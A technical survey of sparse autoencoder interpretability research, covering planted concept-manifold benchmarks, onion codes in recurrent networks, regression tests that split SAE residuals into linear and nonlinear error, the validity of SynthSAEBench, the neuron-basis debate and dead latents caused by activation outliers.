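In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 48 planted manifolds, with six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each manifold is centred on the origin, scaled to the same average size, and placed in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each input is the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, with almost no noise. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million inputs, using values of $k$ from 3 to 25.

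They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold.

| Regime | Latents for one manifold | How the latents fire |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About one per dimension of its subspace | All together |
| Shattering | Many more | Each on its own patch, rarely together |
| Dilution | Many more | In overlapping groups |

To measure how well latents captured a manifold, Bhalla and colleagues selected the few whose directions fit it best, one for each dimension of its subspace. They calculated how much of the manifold's variance these latents reconstructed. This score, the restricted $R^2$, was highest near $k = 4$. It fell at lower $k$, where unrelated manifolds shared latents, and at higher $k$, where many redundant latents fired for each point.

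The subspaces have 2.6 dimensions on average, so four active manifolds need between ten and eleven active latents for an exact reconstruction. Yet the best value of $k$ was 4, which allows only one latent per manifold. The score may partly explain this. It counts two latents for a circle, so an SAE that reconstructs the circle perfectly with four latents would score only 0.5 if the other two supply half of the variance. In the firing patterns, the groups of latents were clearest when $k$ was between about 8 and 16, a range that includes the expected number.

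Two other measures described the regimes. Support size is the number of latents that fire on at least 10% of a manifold's points. Receptive field spread is the typical distance between the points on which a latent fires, relative to the size of the manifold. Support size can miss fine tiling. If 16 latents shared a circle equally, each would fire on about 6% of its points, so the support size would be zero.

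The benchmark is also easier than it looks. Its 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, just below the 128 available, so it contains no superposition by Bhalla and colleagues' definition. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, adds superposition by placing 128 features, half of them curved, in 128 dimensions. Avoiding superposition would take about 240 dimensions. A TopK SAE reached an average restricted $R^2$ of about 0.53. Its activations could be negative, so a perfect set of directions could have scored 1. Dictionaries made of groups of latents scored between 0.93 and 0.97, and a method that knew the true subspaces scored 0.99. The data follow exactly the model that the group dictionaries assume, so the gap between them and the SAE is probably larger than it would be on a real network.

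The residual can be small even when the restricted $R^2$ is low. If 16 latents tile a circle, with one active at a time, they leave only 1.3% of its variance unexplained. But the best two latents cover only an eighth of the circle, so the restricted $R^2$ is about 0.12.

### Finding manifolds from firing patterns

Since all three regimes can leave a small residual, Bhalla and colleagues looked for manifolds in the latents' firings instead. They recorded each latent as on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

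$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of a whole pattern of firings, and the $h_i$ terms account for how often each latent fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures whether latents $i$ and $j$ fire together more or less often than the rest of the model predicts. Couplings within a manifold's group are mostly positive under capture, negative under shattering and mixed under dilution. A standard community-detection algorithm then groups the latents with strong couplings of either sign. The groups matched the planted manifolds, and summing each group's contributions reproduced the manifolds' shapes, even outside the capture regime.

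So most of the evidence about manifolds on this benchmark comes from the firings, but these can look similar for a manifold and for mutually exclusive features. In SynthSAEBench, the children of one parent never fire together, so their latents would have negative couplings, like latents that tile a circle. The group's contributions can distinguish the two cases, because they form a continuous curve for a tiled circle, apart from small gaps if only one latent fires at a time, and separate lines from the origin for separate features. When only one latent fires at a time, the residual also helps, because a circle leaves a continuous range of errors in the group's plane, while separate, correctly learned features leave none.

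Couplings can also appear without any features. For example, two latents that point in opposite directions rarely fire together on Gaussian noise. The experimenter should therefore fit the same model to a null dataset.

### Onion codes

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found an encoding that does not give each feature a subspace of its own. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and store it in a single vector, to memorise up to nine symbols and repeat them. There were 30 possible symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 entries in the vector, gave each symbol roughly the same direction wherever it appeared and used its scale to represent its position:

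$$h \approx \sum_j s_j\, e_j$$

Here $e_j$ is the direction of the symbol in position $j$, and the scale $s_j$ shrinks with each position. The network first reads out the symbol with the largest scale, subtracts it, and can then read the next one.

To test this, Csordás and colleagues tried to change one symbol in the stored sequence by subtracting its vector at the right scale and adding another symbol's vector at the same scale. In networks with 64 entries, this produced the intended sequence 87% of the time. Edits based on a separate subspace for each position never worked, and edits based on one for each pair of neighbouring symbols worked 1% of the time. The search for subspaces succeeded on networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs as input, so the method was probably not at fault. Networks with 1,024 entries did use a separate subspace for each position.

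An SAE could reconstruct an onion code perfectly and still miss what it represents. Suppose the symbols have perpendicular directions and each position has half the scale of the one before. The sequence A, B, A becomes

$$1\,A + 0.5\,B + 0.25\,A = 1.25\,A + 0.5\,B$$

An SAE with one latent per symbol reproduces this exactly, with activations of 1.25 and 0.5. There is no residual, but no latent represents "A in third position". That information is only in the exact value of an activation, which researchers usually interpret as a feature's strength. (In the trained networks, the scale also differs somewhat between entries of the vector, so a real SAE would leave a small error.)

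If L0 is too low, a tiny residual can contain most of the sequence. Suppose a sequence has nine different symbols and the SAE can activate only four latents. The SAE keeps the four symbols encoded with the largest magnitudes and explains 99.6% of the activation's squared length, but loses the other five symbols. Most researchers would dismiss the remaining 0.4% as noise. To discover the loss, they would have to give the network the reconstruction and check whether it could still repeat the sequence.

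Csordás and colleagues did not look for onion codes in transformers, the networks behind current language models. They also point out that such a code suits sequences that the network reads back in order, not memories it must access in any order. They still think similar codes might appear in language models because these models, though far larger than the GRUs, also have many more features to fit into each vector.

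## Using regression to split a residual into its sources

The checks described so far either need the planted features or test for one kind of residual at a time. Engels and colleagues proposed two tests, both ordinary linear regressions, that work on any network because they need only the activations and the residuals. The norm test predicts the squared length of the residual from the activation, and the vector test predicts the residual itself. Both should succeed if the residual consists of missed features. Engels and colleagues assume that a linear function cannot predict the errors an SAE introduces.

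### Predicting the squared length

Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the residual. The norm test looks for a vector $a$ and a constant $c$ such that

$$a \cdot x + c \approx \lVert e \rVert^2$$

and reports $R^2$, the share of the variance in $\lVert e \rVert^2$ that the fit explains on new inputs.

Suppose the residual contains only missed features, all directions are perpendicular, and feature $i$ always fires at strength $s_i$. The squared length of the residual is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the missed features that are on. If $a$ is the sum of the missed directions, each multiplied by its strength, the learned features contribute nothing to $a \cdot x$ and

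$$a \cdot x = \sum_{i\ \text{missed}} s_i w_i = \sum_{i\ \text{missed}} w_i^2 = \lVert e \rVert^2$$

The middle step works because $w_i$ is always either 0 or $s_i$. The fit is perfect, with an $R^2$ of 1.

$R^2$ is 0 for Gaussian noise centred on zero. Reversing the sign of the noise leaves its squared length unchanged but reverses its contribution to $a \cdot x$ for any $a$. Since both signs are equally likely, no linear function of the activation can predict the squared length.

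Features with varying strengths fall between these extremes. If they are rare, independent and perpendicular, and all have the same distribution of strengths $s$, the best fit has

$$R^2 = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}[s^3]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]\;\mathbb{E}[s^4]}$$

This is 0.99 for strengths with a mean of 5 and a spread of 0.5, like those in SynthSAEBench. It is 0.94 for strengths distributed evenly between 0 and 1, and 0.75 for exponentially distributed ones.

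Engels and colleagues also work out a case in which strengths follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so that a feature takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on. They print a correlation of $6/\sqrt{66}$, about 0.73, between the prediction and the squared length. But their own formula gives

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{11}\,\sqrt{4}} = \frac{6}{\sqrt{44}} \approx 0.90$$

A direct calculation confirms this. For such a strength $w$, the covariance of $w$ and $w^2$ is 3 and their variances are 1 and 11, so the correlation is $3/\sqrt{11}$ and $R^2$ is 0.82, not the printed 0.55. The error makes the test look more sensitive to varying strengths than it is. Features with strengths this variable could produce the norm fits seen on language models, which range from 0.70 to 0.95.

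Superposition is a bigger problem because the vector $a$ contains every missed direction. An active feature's contribution to $a \cdot x$ therefore includes its overlap with all the other missed features, even those that are off. Engels and colleagues argue that the fit should still be good if the directions are almost perpendicular and few features fire together, but this is too optimistic for random directions. In the earlier example of 1,000 missed features in 100 dimensions, the best linear fit explains only about 12% of the variance in squared length, even if the activation contains only missed features. With many more features than dimensions, $R^2$ is roughly the number of dimensions divided by the number of features.

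### Predicting the residual itself

The vector test fits a matrix $B$ and a constant vector $c$:

$$Bx + c \approx e$$

Engels and colleagues report the average $R^2$ over the coordinates of $e$. If the missed features are perpendicular to all the learned ones, $B$ can project the activation onto the space spanned by the missed features. This removes the learned features and keeps the missed ones, so the fit is perfect.

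Engels and colleagues call the predicted part of the residual linear error and the rest nonlinear error. They also calculate how much of the activation's variance remains unexplained after adding the prediction to the SAE's reconstruction:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\left(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx + c\right)$$

The names suggest that linear error is missed features and nonlinear error is something else, but planted examples show that neither need be true.

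Noise that is already in the activation counts as partly linear, because the regression's input contains the same noise. Suppose an SAE subtracts every planted feature exactly and leaves only noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction. Along a direction where the features have variance $s^2$, the regression explains a share

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}$$

of the noise. If the features have no variance along that direction, the activation there is pure noise, and the prediction is perfect. For example, if a 100-dimensional activation has noise of variance 1 everywhere and features of variance 99 in only 20 dimensions, the noise makes up just 5% of the total variance. But the regression predicts 80% of the residual, although the dictionary has missed nothing.

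A merged latent can also leave purely linear error. In the earlier example, one latent $v$ represented both "dog" and "golden retriever" and fired at $v \cdot x$ on every input. Its residual is $x - v(v \cdot x)$, which is linear in $x$. The norm test also gives a perfect score, because the example has only three possible inputs, which do not lie on one line, and a linear function with a constant can take any three values on them.

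The residual of a curved feature can be almost entirely nonlinear without containing any noise. If eight latents cover a circle and one fires at a time, the regression explains only 5% of the residual. The norm test scores 0 because the errors on one side of the circle repeat on the opposite side.

The table shows the exact or approximate $R^2$ for each planted source on its own.

| Source of the residual | Vector test | Norm test |
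|---|---|---|
| Missed features, all directions perpendicular, constant strengths | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 missed features in 100 dimensions, random directions | Their share of the activation's variance | At most about 0.12 |
| The merged pair | 1 | 1 |
| A circle covered by eight latents | 0.05 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise in the activation | 0 to 1, depending on the features' variance | 0 |
| Independent Gaussian noise added by the SAE | 0 | 0 |

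Together, the two tests can identify some sources that neither can identify alone. For example, a high vector score with a norm score near zero suggests noise in the activation, but missed features in heavy superposition could also produce this pattern.

### A calibration with known sources

Engels and colleagues tested the vector regression on data whose sources they controlled. Their planted features were the dictionary vectors of an existing SAE, so the directions and firing patterns resembled those found in a language model. The SAE had about 16,000 latents, with 68 active on average, and came from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. The procedure was as follows:

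1. Pass real activations through the SAE and keep the reconstructions. Each one is a sparse sum of known dictionary vectors, and it serves as a new activation $x'$.
2. Pass $x'$ through the same SAE again, but mask some of the latents. The masked latents become missed features.
3. Add Gaussian noise to $x'$ to imitate dense error, the part of an activation that no sparse dictionary can represent.
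4. Add Gaussian noise to the second reconstruction to imitate error that the SAE introduces.
5. Run the regression for different numbers of masked latents and different amounts of noise.

Missed features are supposed to be linear, so if the method works, the nonlinear share should stay the same however many latents are masked. This share is the estimate of introduced error. The total unexplained share falls as fewer latents are masked, and subtracting the nonlinear share from its final level gives the estimate of dense error.

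The estimates followed the true amounts of noise closely. The table gives the correlations.

| | Estimated dense error | Estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the input | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Noise added to the reconstruction | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The small correlation of 0.14 matches the prediction of the formula for noise. The regression cannot predict all of the noise that shares a direction with features, and the unpredicted part counts as introduced error.

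The calibration therefore confirms that noise in the activation ends up in the linear part. It also gives a way to separate this noise from missed features, because only the missed features disappear as the dictionary grows. But a high correlation shows only that an estimate rises and falls with the true amount. An estimate that was always half the true value would still have a correlation of 1.

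The calibration also assumes that regression cannot predict the error an SAE introduces. It imitates this error with independent noise, but a real SAE may introduce linear errors, which regression can predict, by merging features or shrinking their strengths. The planted data contain no curved features and consist of the SAE's own dictionary vectors, so the SAE is unusually well suited to them.

### Why the method failed on random vectors

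Engels and colleagues then repeated the test with 100,000 random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time and firing rates that followed a power law. They simulated the SAE by masking some of the vectors in the sum. This time the nonlinear share varied. The variance explained by the reconstruction and regression together formed a parabola with its lowest point in the middle, even without added noise.

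They suggest that random vectors lack the structure of SAE dictionary vectors. A short calculation shows why this would produce a parabola. Let $K$ be the sum of the features that the SAE keeps and $M$ the sum of those it misses, so that $x = K + M$. Suppose that $K$ and $M$ are independent, that each has equal variance in every direction, and that the missed features account for a share $f$ of the total variance. Since linear regression depends only on means, variances and covariances, the best prediction of $M$ is simply $f x$, apart from a constant. The error of this prediction is

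$$M - f(K + M) = (1-f)M - fK$$

and its share of the activation's variance is

$$(1-f)^2 f + f^2(1-f) = f(1-f)$$

This is zero when the SAE misses nothing or everything, and it peaks at 0.25 when the missed features account for half the variance. The total variance explained is one minus this, a parabola with its minimum at that halfway point. The calculation is approximate for the power-law data, where a few common features may give some directions more variance than others.

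All of this "nonlinear error" comes from missed features. Neither the vector test nor the spectrum of the residual can distinguish missed features from Gaussian noise with the same covariance.

The same problem would affect SynthSAEBench, which also has random directions. Even a perfect dictionary of its 4,096 most common features would miss about a quarter of the variance. The regression would then label roughly three quarters of the residual as nonlinear, although the SAE had introduced no error. Anyone using this test on planted data should first run it with exact dictionary vectors and exact strengths, because any nonlinear error in that run comes from the geometry of the features.

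The method works better if missed and learned features vary along different directions, as they apparently did in the calibration with SAE dictionary vectors. But the calibration could mask only features that an SAE had already learned, and the language model features that SAEs never learn may not vary along different directions from the learned ones.

### The split in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

Engels and colleagues applied both tests to 329 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted the regressions on 150,000 and scored them on the rest. They used only tokens after position 200 in each text, because SAEs reconstruct earlier tokens more easily.

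The norm test explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in squared length. Fits were weaker in the first and last few layers. The full activation predicted squared length better than token identity, activation length, the number of active latents or the model's loss did, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better.

Many missed features with random directions would score close to zero, so they can't easily explain fits this good. Either the missed directions have a lot in common, or a few linearly represented properties of the text determine how hard an activation is to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues also found that a small SAE's error on a token strongly predicts a large SAE's error on the same token, so larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones.

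The vector test explained between 15% and 72% of the residual, and less for SAEs with more latents or more active latents. Engels and colleagues summarise this as about half, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that averaging $R^2$ over coordinates does not give the share of the residual's total variance that the regression explains. Suppose one coordinate of the residual has variance 9 and an $R^2$ of 0.1, and nine others each have variance 1 and an $R^2$ of 0.7. The average $R^2$ is 0.64, but the regression explains only 40% of the total variance.

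In the middle layers, the nonlinear share of the activation's variance stayed roughly constant as the number of latents grew, provided that L0 stayed the same. It fell slightly with width in other layers, and it fell when L0 rose. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, Engels and colleagues put the constant level at 0.122. They fitted the total unexplained share with

$$0.186 + 2.708\, m^{-0.317}$$

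where $m$ is the number of latents. The table uses this fit and follows the interpretation of the calibration.

| Part of the activation's variance | 16,000 latents | 1 million latents | Limit of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, read as introduced error | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Linear and permanent, read as dense error | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Linear and shrinking, read as missed features | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0 |
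| Total unexplained | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The third row has the best support. The linear part shrinks as the dictionary grows, as expected if the SAE is learning missed features, but separating merged features would also shrink it. The second row depends on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the widths that Engels and colleagues measured, as noted in the survey.

The first row is harder to interpret. Missed features in superposition could contribute to it, as they did with the random vectors. If Gemma's activations had equal variance in all directions and the whole residual were missed features, the nonlinear share would fall from 0.21 with 16,000 latents to 0.17 with a million. The measured share is lower and does not fall, so missed features in superposition are unlikely to be the main source. A flat share is consistent with errors that the SAE introduces, but also with curved features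 that have many dimensions, because adding latents barely reduces the error on them.

One experiment suggests that the encoder causes little of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that chooses latents step by step for each input, and kept the number of active latents the same. The total unexplained share fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear share hardly changed. If the SAE does introduce the nonlinear error, most of it probably comes from the dictionary vectors or the limit on active latents.

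They also checked whether shrinkage alone could explain the linear part, since Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. If every feature shrank by the same proportion, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5, which rules out uniform shrinkage as the whole explanation but does not rule out merging.

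### Training SAEs on the two parts

Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear part and another on the nonlinear part to test whether the two differ. Both parts came from the residual of one 16,000-latent SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and were about equal in size. The SAE trained on linear error left 0.54 of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 0.59. The linear-error SAE's latents scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. The linear part also scored higher on the norm test.

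Engels and colleagues take these differences as evidence that the nonlinear part contains fewer missed features. However, the comparison favours the linear part. Apart from a constant, linear error is $Bx$, the activation multiplied by a matrix. If the activation is a sparse sum of features, then so is $Bx$, with the same features firing at the same strengths in new directions. These include features the original SAE had already learned, so an SAE should find sparse structure in $Bx$ even if the original dictionary had missed nothing.

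The gap of 0.05 is also small. It is hard to tell how much sparse structure either part contains without training the same SAE on Gaussian data with that part's covariance.

An SAE's output at one layer can be partly predicted from the outputs of SAEs on earlier components of the network. Engels and colleagues used this to investigate where the nonlinear error comes from. The earlier SAEs' outputs explained 4 to 14% of it. The SAE's own output explained 50%, but Engels and colleagues caution that this figure may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly a function of that output.

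The unexplained shares depend on which tokens the researchers include. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction can hold most of an activation's variance, because a few entries take very large values at certain tokens. An SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, which inflates its overall score. If the direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported unexplained share.

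In their data, $w_1$ was 0.70 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B. Leaving out the first token reduced the Llama figure to 0.03, so Engels and colleagues' Llama results should be largely unaffected. The effect is probably also much weaker in their Gemma data, because if one well-reconstructed direction still held 70% of the variance there, an unexplained share of 0.31 would mean that the SAE had explained none of the rest.

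### Medical text and other later uses

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) used both tests to compare SAEs trained on different data. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 using only medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. They reasoned that a dictionary of fixed size would miss fewer features if it covered only one subject. Their SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general-purpose ones.

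On Gemma 2 9B, the medical SAEs' residuals and their squared lengths were both less predictable than Gemma Scope's, and the nonlinear share was higher. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the medical SAEs had learned most of the linear features and left a smaller, more purely nonlinear residual.

The lower vector score and the smaller total error fit that conclusion. The higher nonlinear share is less encouraging than the paper suggests, because the paper defines it as a share of the activation's variance, not of the residual's. The medical SAEs therefore left more nonlinear error relative to the activation, not just a larger proportion of a smaller residual. Based on the calibration, this would mean they missed fewer features but introduced more error of their own. The different text could also explain the increase, since restricting the subject changes which directions vary and therefore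 how much a linear regression can predict.

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) used the SAE's latents, rather than the activation, to predict the residual. The predictor included linear terms and products of pairs of latents, and it reduced the error on OpenLLaMA-3B by 23.4%. Linear terms made up 95.5% of the correction and products 4.5%, which Claflin takes as evidence of both missing features and nonlinear combinations.

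"Linear" has a different meaning here, because the added terms are a linear function of the latents. Adding them is equivalent to changing the dictionary vectors, which can't reduce the error of a decoder that already minimises squared error. The gain probably arose because Claflin limited the SAE to its 250 strongest latents for this comparison, which raised its reconstruction error from 0.136 to 0.367. The linear terms could then compensate for the latents that the limit had switched off, so the 95.5% is weak evidence about features missing from the dictionary.

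Engels and colleagues suggested giving SAEs a dense side channel for subspaces the SAEs fail to learn. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues add a small linear path alongside BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs to absorb structure that a sparse dictionary represents badly. On planted data, such a path could remove dense signals, but it could also absorb missed or merged features if they varied along only a few directions. The experimenter would need to check which the path had learned.

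The split could also help explain why residuals affect a model's behaviour. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* studies how Gemma 2 2B chooses the right verb form in sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Removing the residuals of SAEs on the model's main activation stream did far more damage than removing those of SAEs on its attention and MLP outputs. A commenter proposed restoring the linear and nonlinear parts separately. If only the nonlinear part mattered, the residual might just keep the activation within the range later layers can handle. If the linear part mattered, it might contain features the SAE missed because they were weak and took up several dimensions.

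The researchers had not tried this, but they replied that swapping in the residual from a sentence with the other verb form made that form more likely. This suggests the residual contains information about the particular sentence. Restoring only the linear part would show whether that information is linearly predictable, but merged features could produce the same result as missed ones.

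## Checking whether the result holds for real networks

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test because an SAE that fails on data built to suit it is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument holds only if the planted data are no harder than real activations in any relevant way, and sometimes they are harder. The test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions had about half the dimensions it needed, so a failure there is weak evidence about language models. Engels and colleagues' regression test worked on SAE dictionary vectors but failed on random vectors, so a researcher who tried only random vectors would have rejected it too soon.

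Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit they don't know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the hierarchy or the amount of superposition, because nobody knows the true values for a language model. They also list as limitations their assumption of linear features, their simplified correlations and the "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to model. Yet they conclude from the imperfect scores on SynthSAEBench that the bottleneck is in SAEs and their training, not in the representation hypothesis. The scores show that SAEs can fail even when all features are linear, but they don't rule out further failures caused by curved features in a real network.

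Passing a test on planted data is weaker evidence about real networks than failing it. Suppose a researcher gives a new method a 20% chance of working on real networks. A method that works there would pass the planted test 95% of the time, and one that doesn't would pass half the time. A failure then lowers the chance to about 2%, but a pass raises it only to 32%. If the planted data were realistic enough that only 10% of the methods that don't work on real networks passed, a pass would raise the chance to 70%. The SAE that Claude tuned on SynthSAEBench detected planted features almost perfectly but still gave mixed results on language models.

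### What SynthSAEBench reproduces

Planted data are more convincing if SAEs behave on them as they do on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five findings from language models that also appear on SynthSAEBench:

1. Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite poor reconstruction.
2. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but have poor latents.
3. Supervised probes detect concepts better than SAE latents do.
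4. A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform almost equally well.

The first two are the most informative, because the ranking could easily have come out differently. The third is unsurprising because probes learn from labels, and the fourth follows mostly from arithmetic and would appear on almost any planted dataset. For the first two, the evidence from language models comes from SAEBench, and Chanin later found that several SAEBench scores don't reliably indicate true recovery.

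None of the five concerns the residual, where SynthSAEBench may match real networks poorly. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, a linear function of the activation explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the residual's squared length. If SynthSAEBench's 12,288 surplus features fired independently, such a function would explain only about 6%, which is the number of dimensions divided by the number of surplus features. Hierarchy should raise this figure, because a learned parent helps to predict when its missed children fire. Experimenters should measure the actual figure in SynthSAEBench before drawing conclusions about real residuals.

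### Random directions and real ones

Experimenters usually plant random directions because they are easy to generate, but GPT-2 responds differently to activations built at random than to real ones. If a researcher gradually changes a real activation in an early layer, the final layer hardly responds at first and then changes abruptly. Giglemiani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, used this behaviour to test activations assembled from SAE dictionary vectors. These closely resembled real activations only when the researchers matched both the number of active latents and the cosine similarities between them. Even then, the initial flat stretch was less pronounced than for real activations.

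Latents that are active together on a real input are related in direction. In SynthSAEBench, hierarchy affects when features fire and how strongly, but not their directions, so "dog" and "golden retriever" are no more similar in direction than any other two features. If their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.5 and the SAE had missed "golden retriever", the "dog" latent could absorb a quarter of the missed feature's squared length. The residual would then contain less of the feature than in the planted test, and what remained would point in a different direction from the feature itself.

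### The dispute over neurons

Cammarata raises a more basic doubt about planting overlapping directions. Researchers came to believe in superposition partly because some neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model, seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks the best-known one, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata's earlier work also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now considers this a misreading too, because no later neuron reads that combination, and suggests instead that a neuron begins with one concept and branches into related ones as it learns.

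Other recent work, on neurons in a language model's MLP layers, supports the idea that neurons are readable. Each of these neurons adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the model's main activation stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) say in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely.

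*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, and adds the name "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

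Progress in interpreting neurons is less dramatic than the published figures suggest. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, while a recent estimate for a newer model is 90%. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, points out that these figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a recount on GPT-2 XL itself, in which about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda thinks several of the essay's examples still look mixed.

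Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, feature directions can still overlap. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition and polysemantic neurons can each occur without the other. For example, a neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition if the features are perpendicular to one another but not aligned with individual neurons. Conversely, GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a stream of 1,600 dimensions. If every neuron had exactly one meaning, there would still be 192 directions per dimension, so they could not all be perpendicular.

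The dispute therefore matters more for choosing which directions to plant than for deciding whether they should overlap. An experimenter who accepts Cammarata's view could plant the neurons' own output vectors, with firings recorded from real text. Some of these features could come in exactly opposite pairs, because a neuron whose positive and negative activations serve different functions represents two features along one line. Random directions in 768 dimensions are almost never close to opposite. This test would treat the neurons' output vectors as the true features, which is correct only if neurons are features.

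An MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions plus a constant, so describing it in terms of neurons also leaves no residual. But ignoring weak activations creates one, and Cammarata says that the share of neurons with one job depends heavily on how far down the range of activations one looks. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's worry that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. The same worry applies to a dictionary with an unexplained residual.

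### Activations with a large constant part

Real activations can also be much more lopsided than planted ones. In some networks, a few entries of the activation vector are large on every input and hardly vary. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this can stop most of an SAE's latents from ever firing. They measure the problem with

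$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each entry. At the start of training, when the constants in the SAE are zero, a latent with encoder vector $w$ computes

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input. If $\gamma$ is large, this term decides whether the latent fires. A latent that points away from $\mu$ gets a negative value on every input, so it never fires and receives no gradient that would change it. For random starting weights, Simon and colleagues derive the share of such latents as

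$$\Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. This gives almost none at a $\gamma$ of 1, 20% at 5 and 39% at 15. In a TopK SAE, latents can also die because the same few always win the competition. With 8,192 latents, of which 64 may fire, about 98% would be dead at a $\gamma$ of 15.

Simon and colleagues compared this with real activations from 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.82 for latents whose values are always negative and 0.89 for those that are dead because other latents always outrank them in TopK. With identical training settings, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2 after training, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts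 protein structures.

Dead latents leave missed features in the residual. Adding more latents would mostly produce more dead ones, so the error would fall slowly as the dictionary grew, and a researcher could mistake the missed features for noise. Simon and colleagues reduced the initial share of dead latents on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5% by subtracting the mean activation before training. Language models seem less at risk, since the same researchers could train SAEs without dead latents on every one they tried.

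The problem would not show up in SynthSAEBench, because its settings imply a $\gamma$ of only about 0.2. Its constant vector has a length of 0.5, and that length would have to be about 420 for $\gamma$ to reach 15.

### One direction with most of the variance

A related problem in language models is that massive activations at certain tokens can put most of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, with several random seeds for each. The dominant direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

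The dominant direction also has many equally good sparse reconstructions. Let $v$ be the dominant direction, $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, and $\theta$ an angle between them. Two latents with the directions

$$\cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u \qquad \text{and} \qquad \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

reconstruct any positive multiple of $v$ exactly if they fire equally, because their $u$ parts cancel. A single latent along $v$ would do the same job, but TopK has no reason to prefer it if the SAE can spare a second active latent. Since $u$ and $\theta$ can be almost anything, SAEs with different seeds choose different latents.

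Removing one of the two latents breaks the cancellation. If $\cos^2\theta$ is 0.1, the error along $u$ is three times as large as the error along $v$. Such latents can therefore appear very important when researchers rank latents by how much the model's predictions worsen without them. In five of the ten models, 44 to 48 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, whereas only 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents would have had no match.

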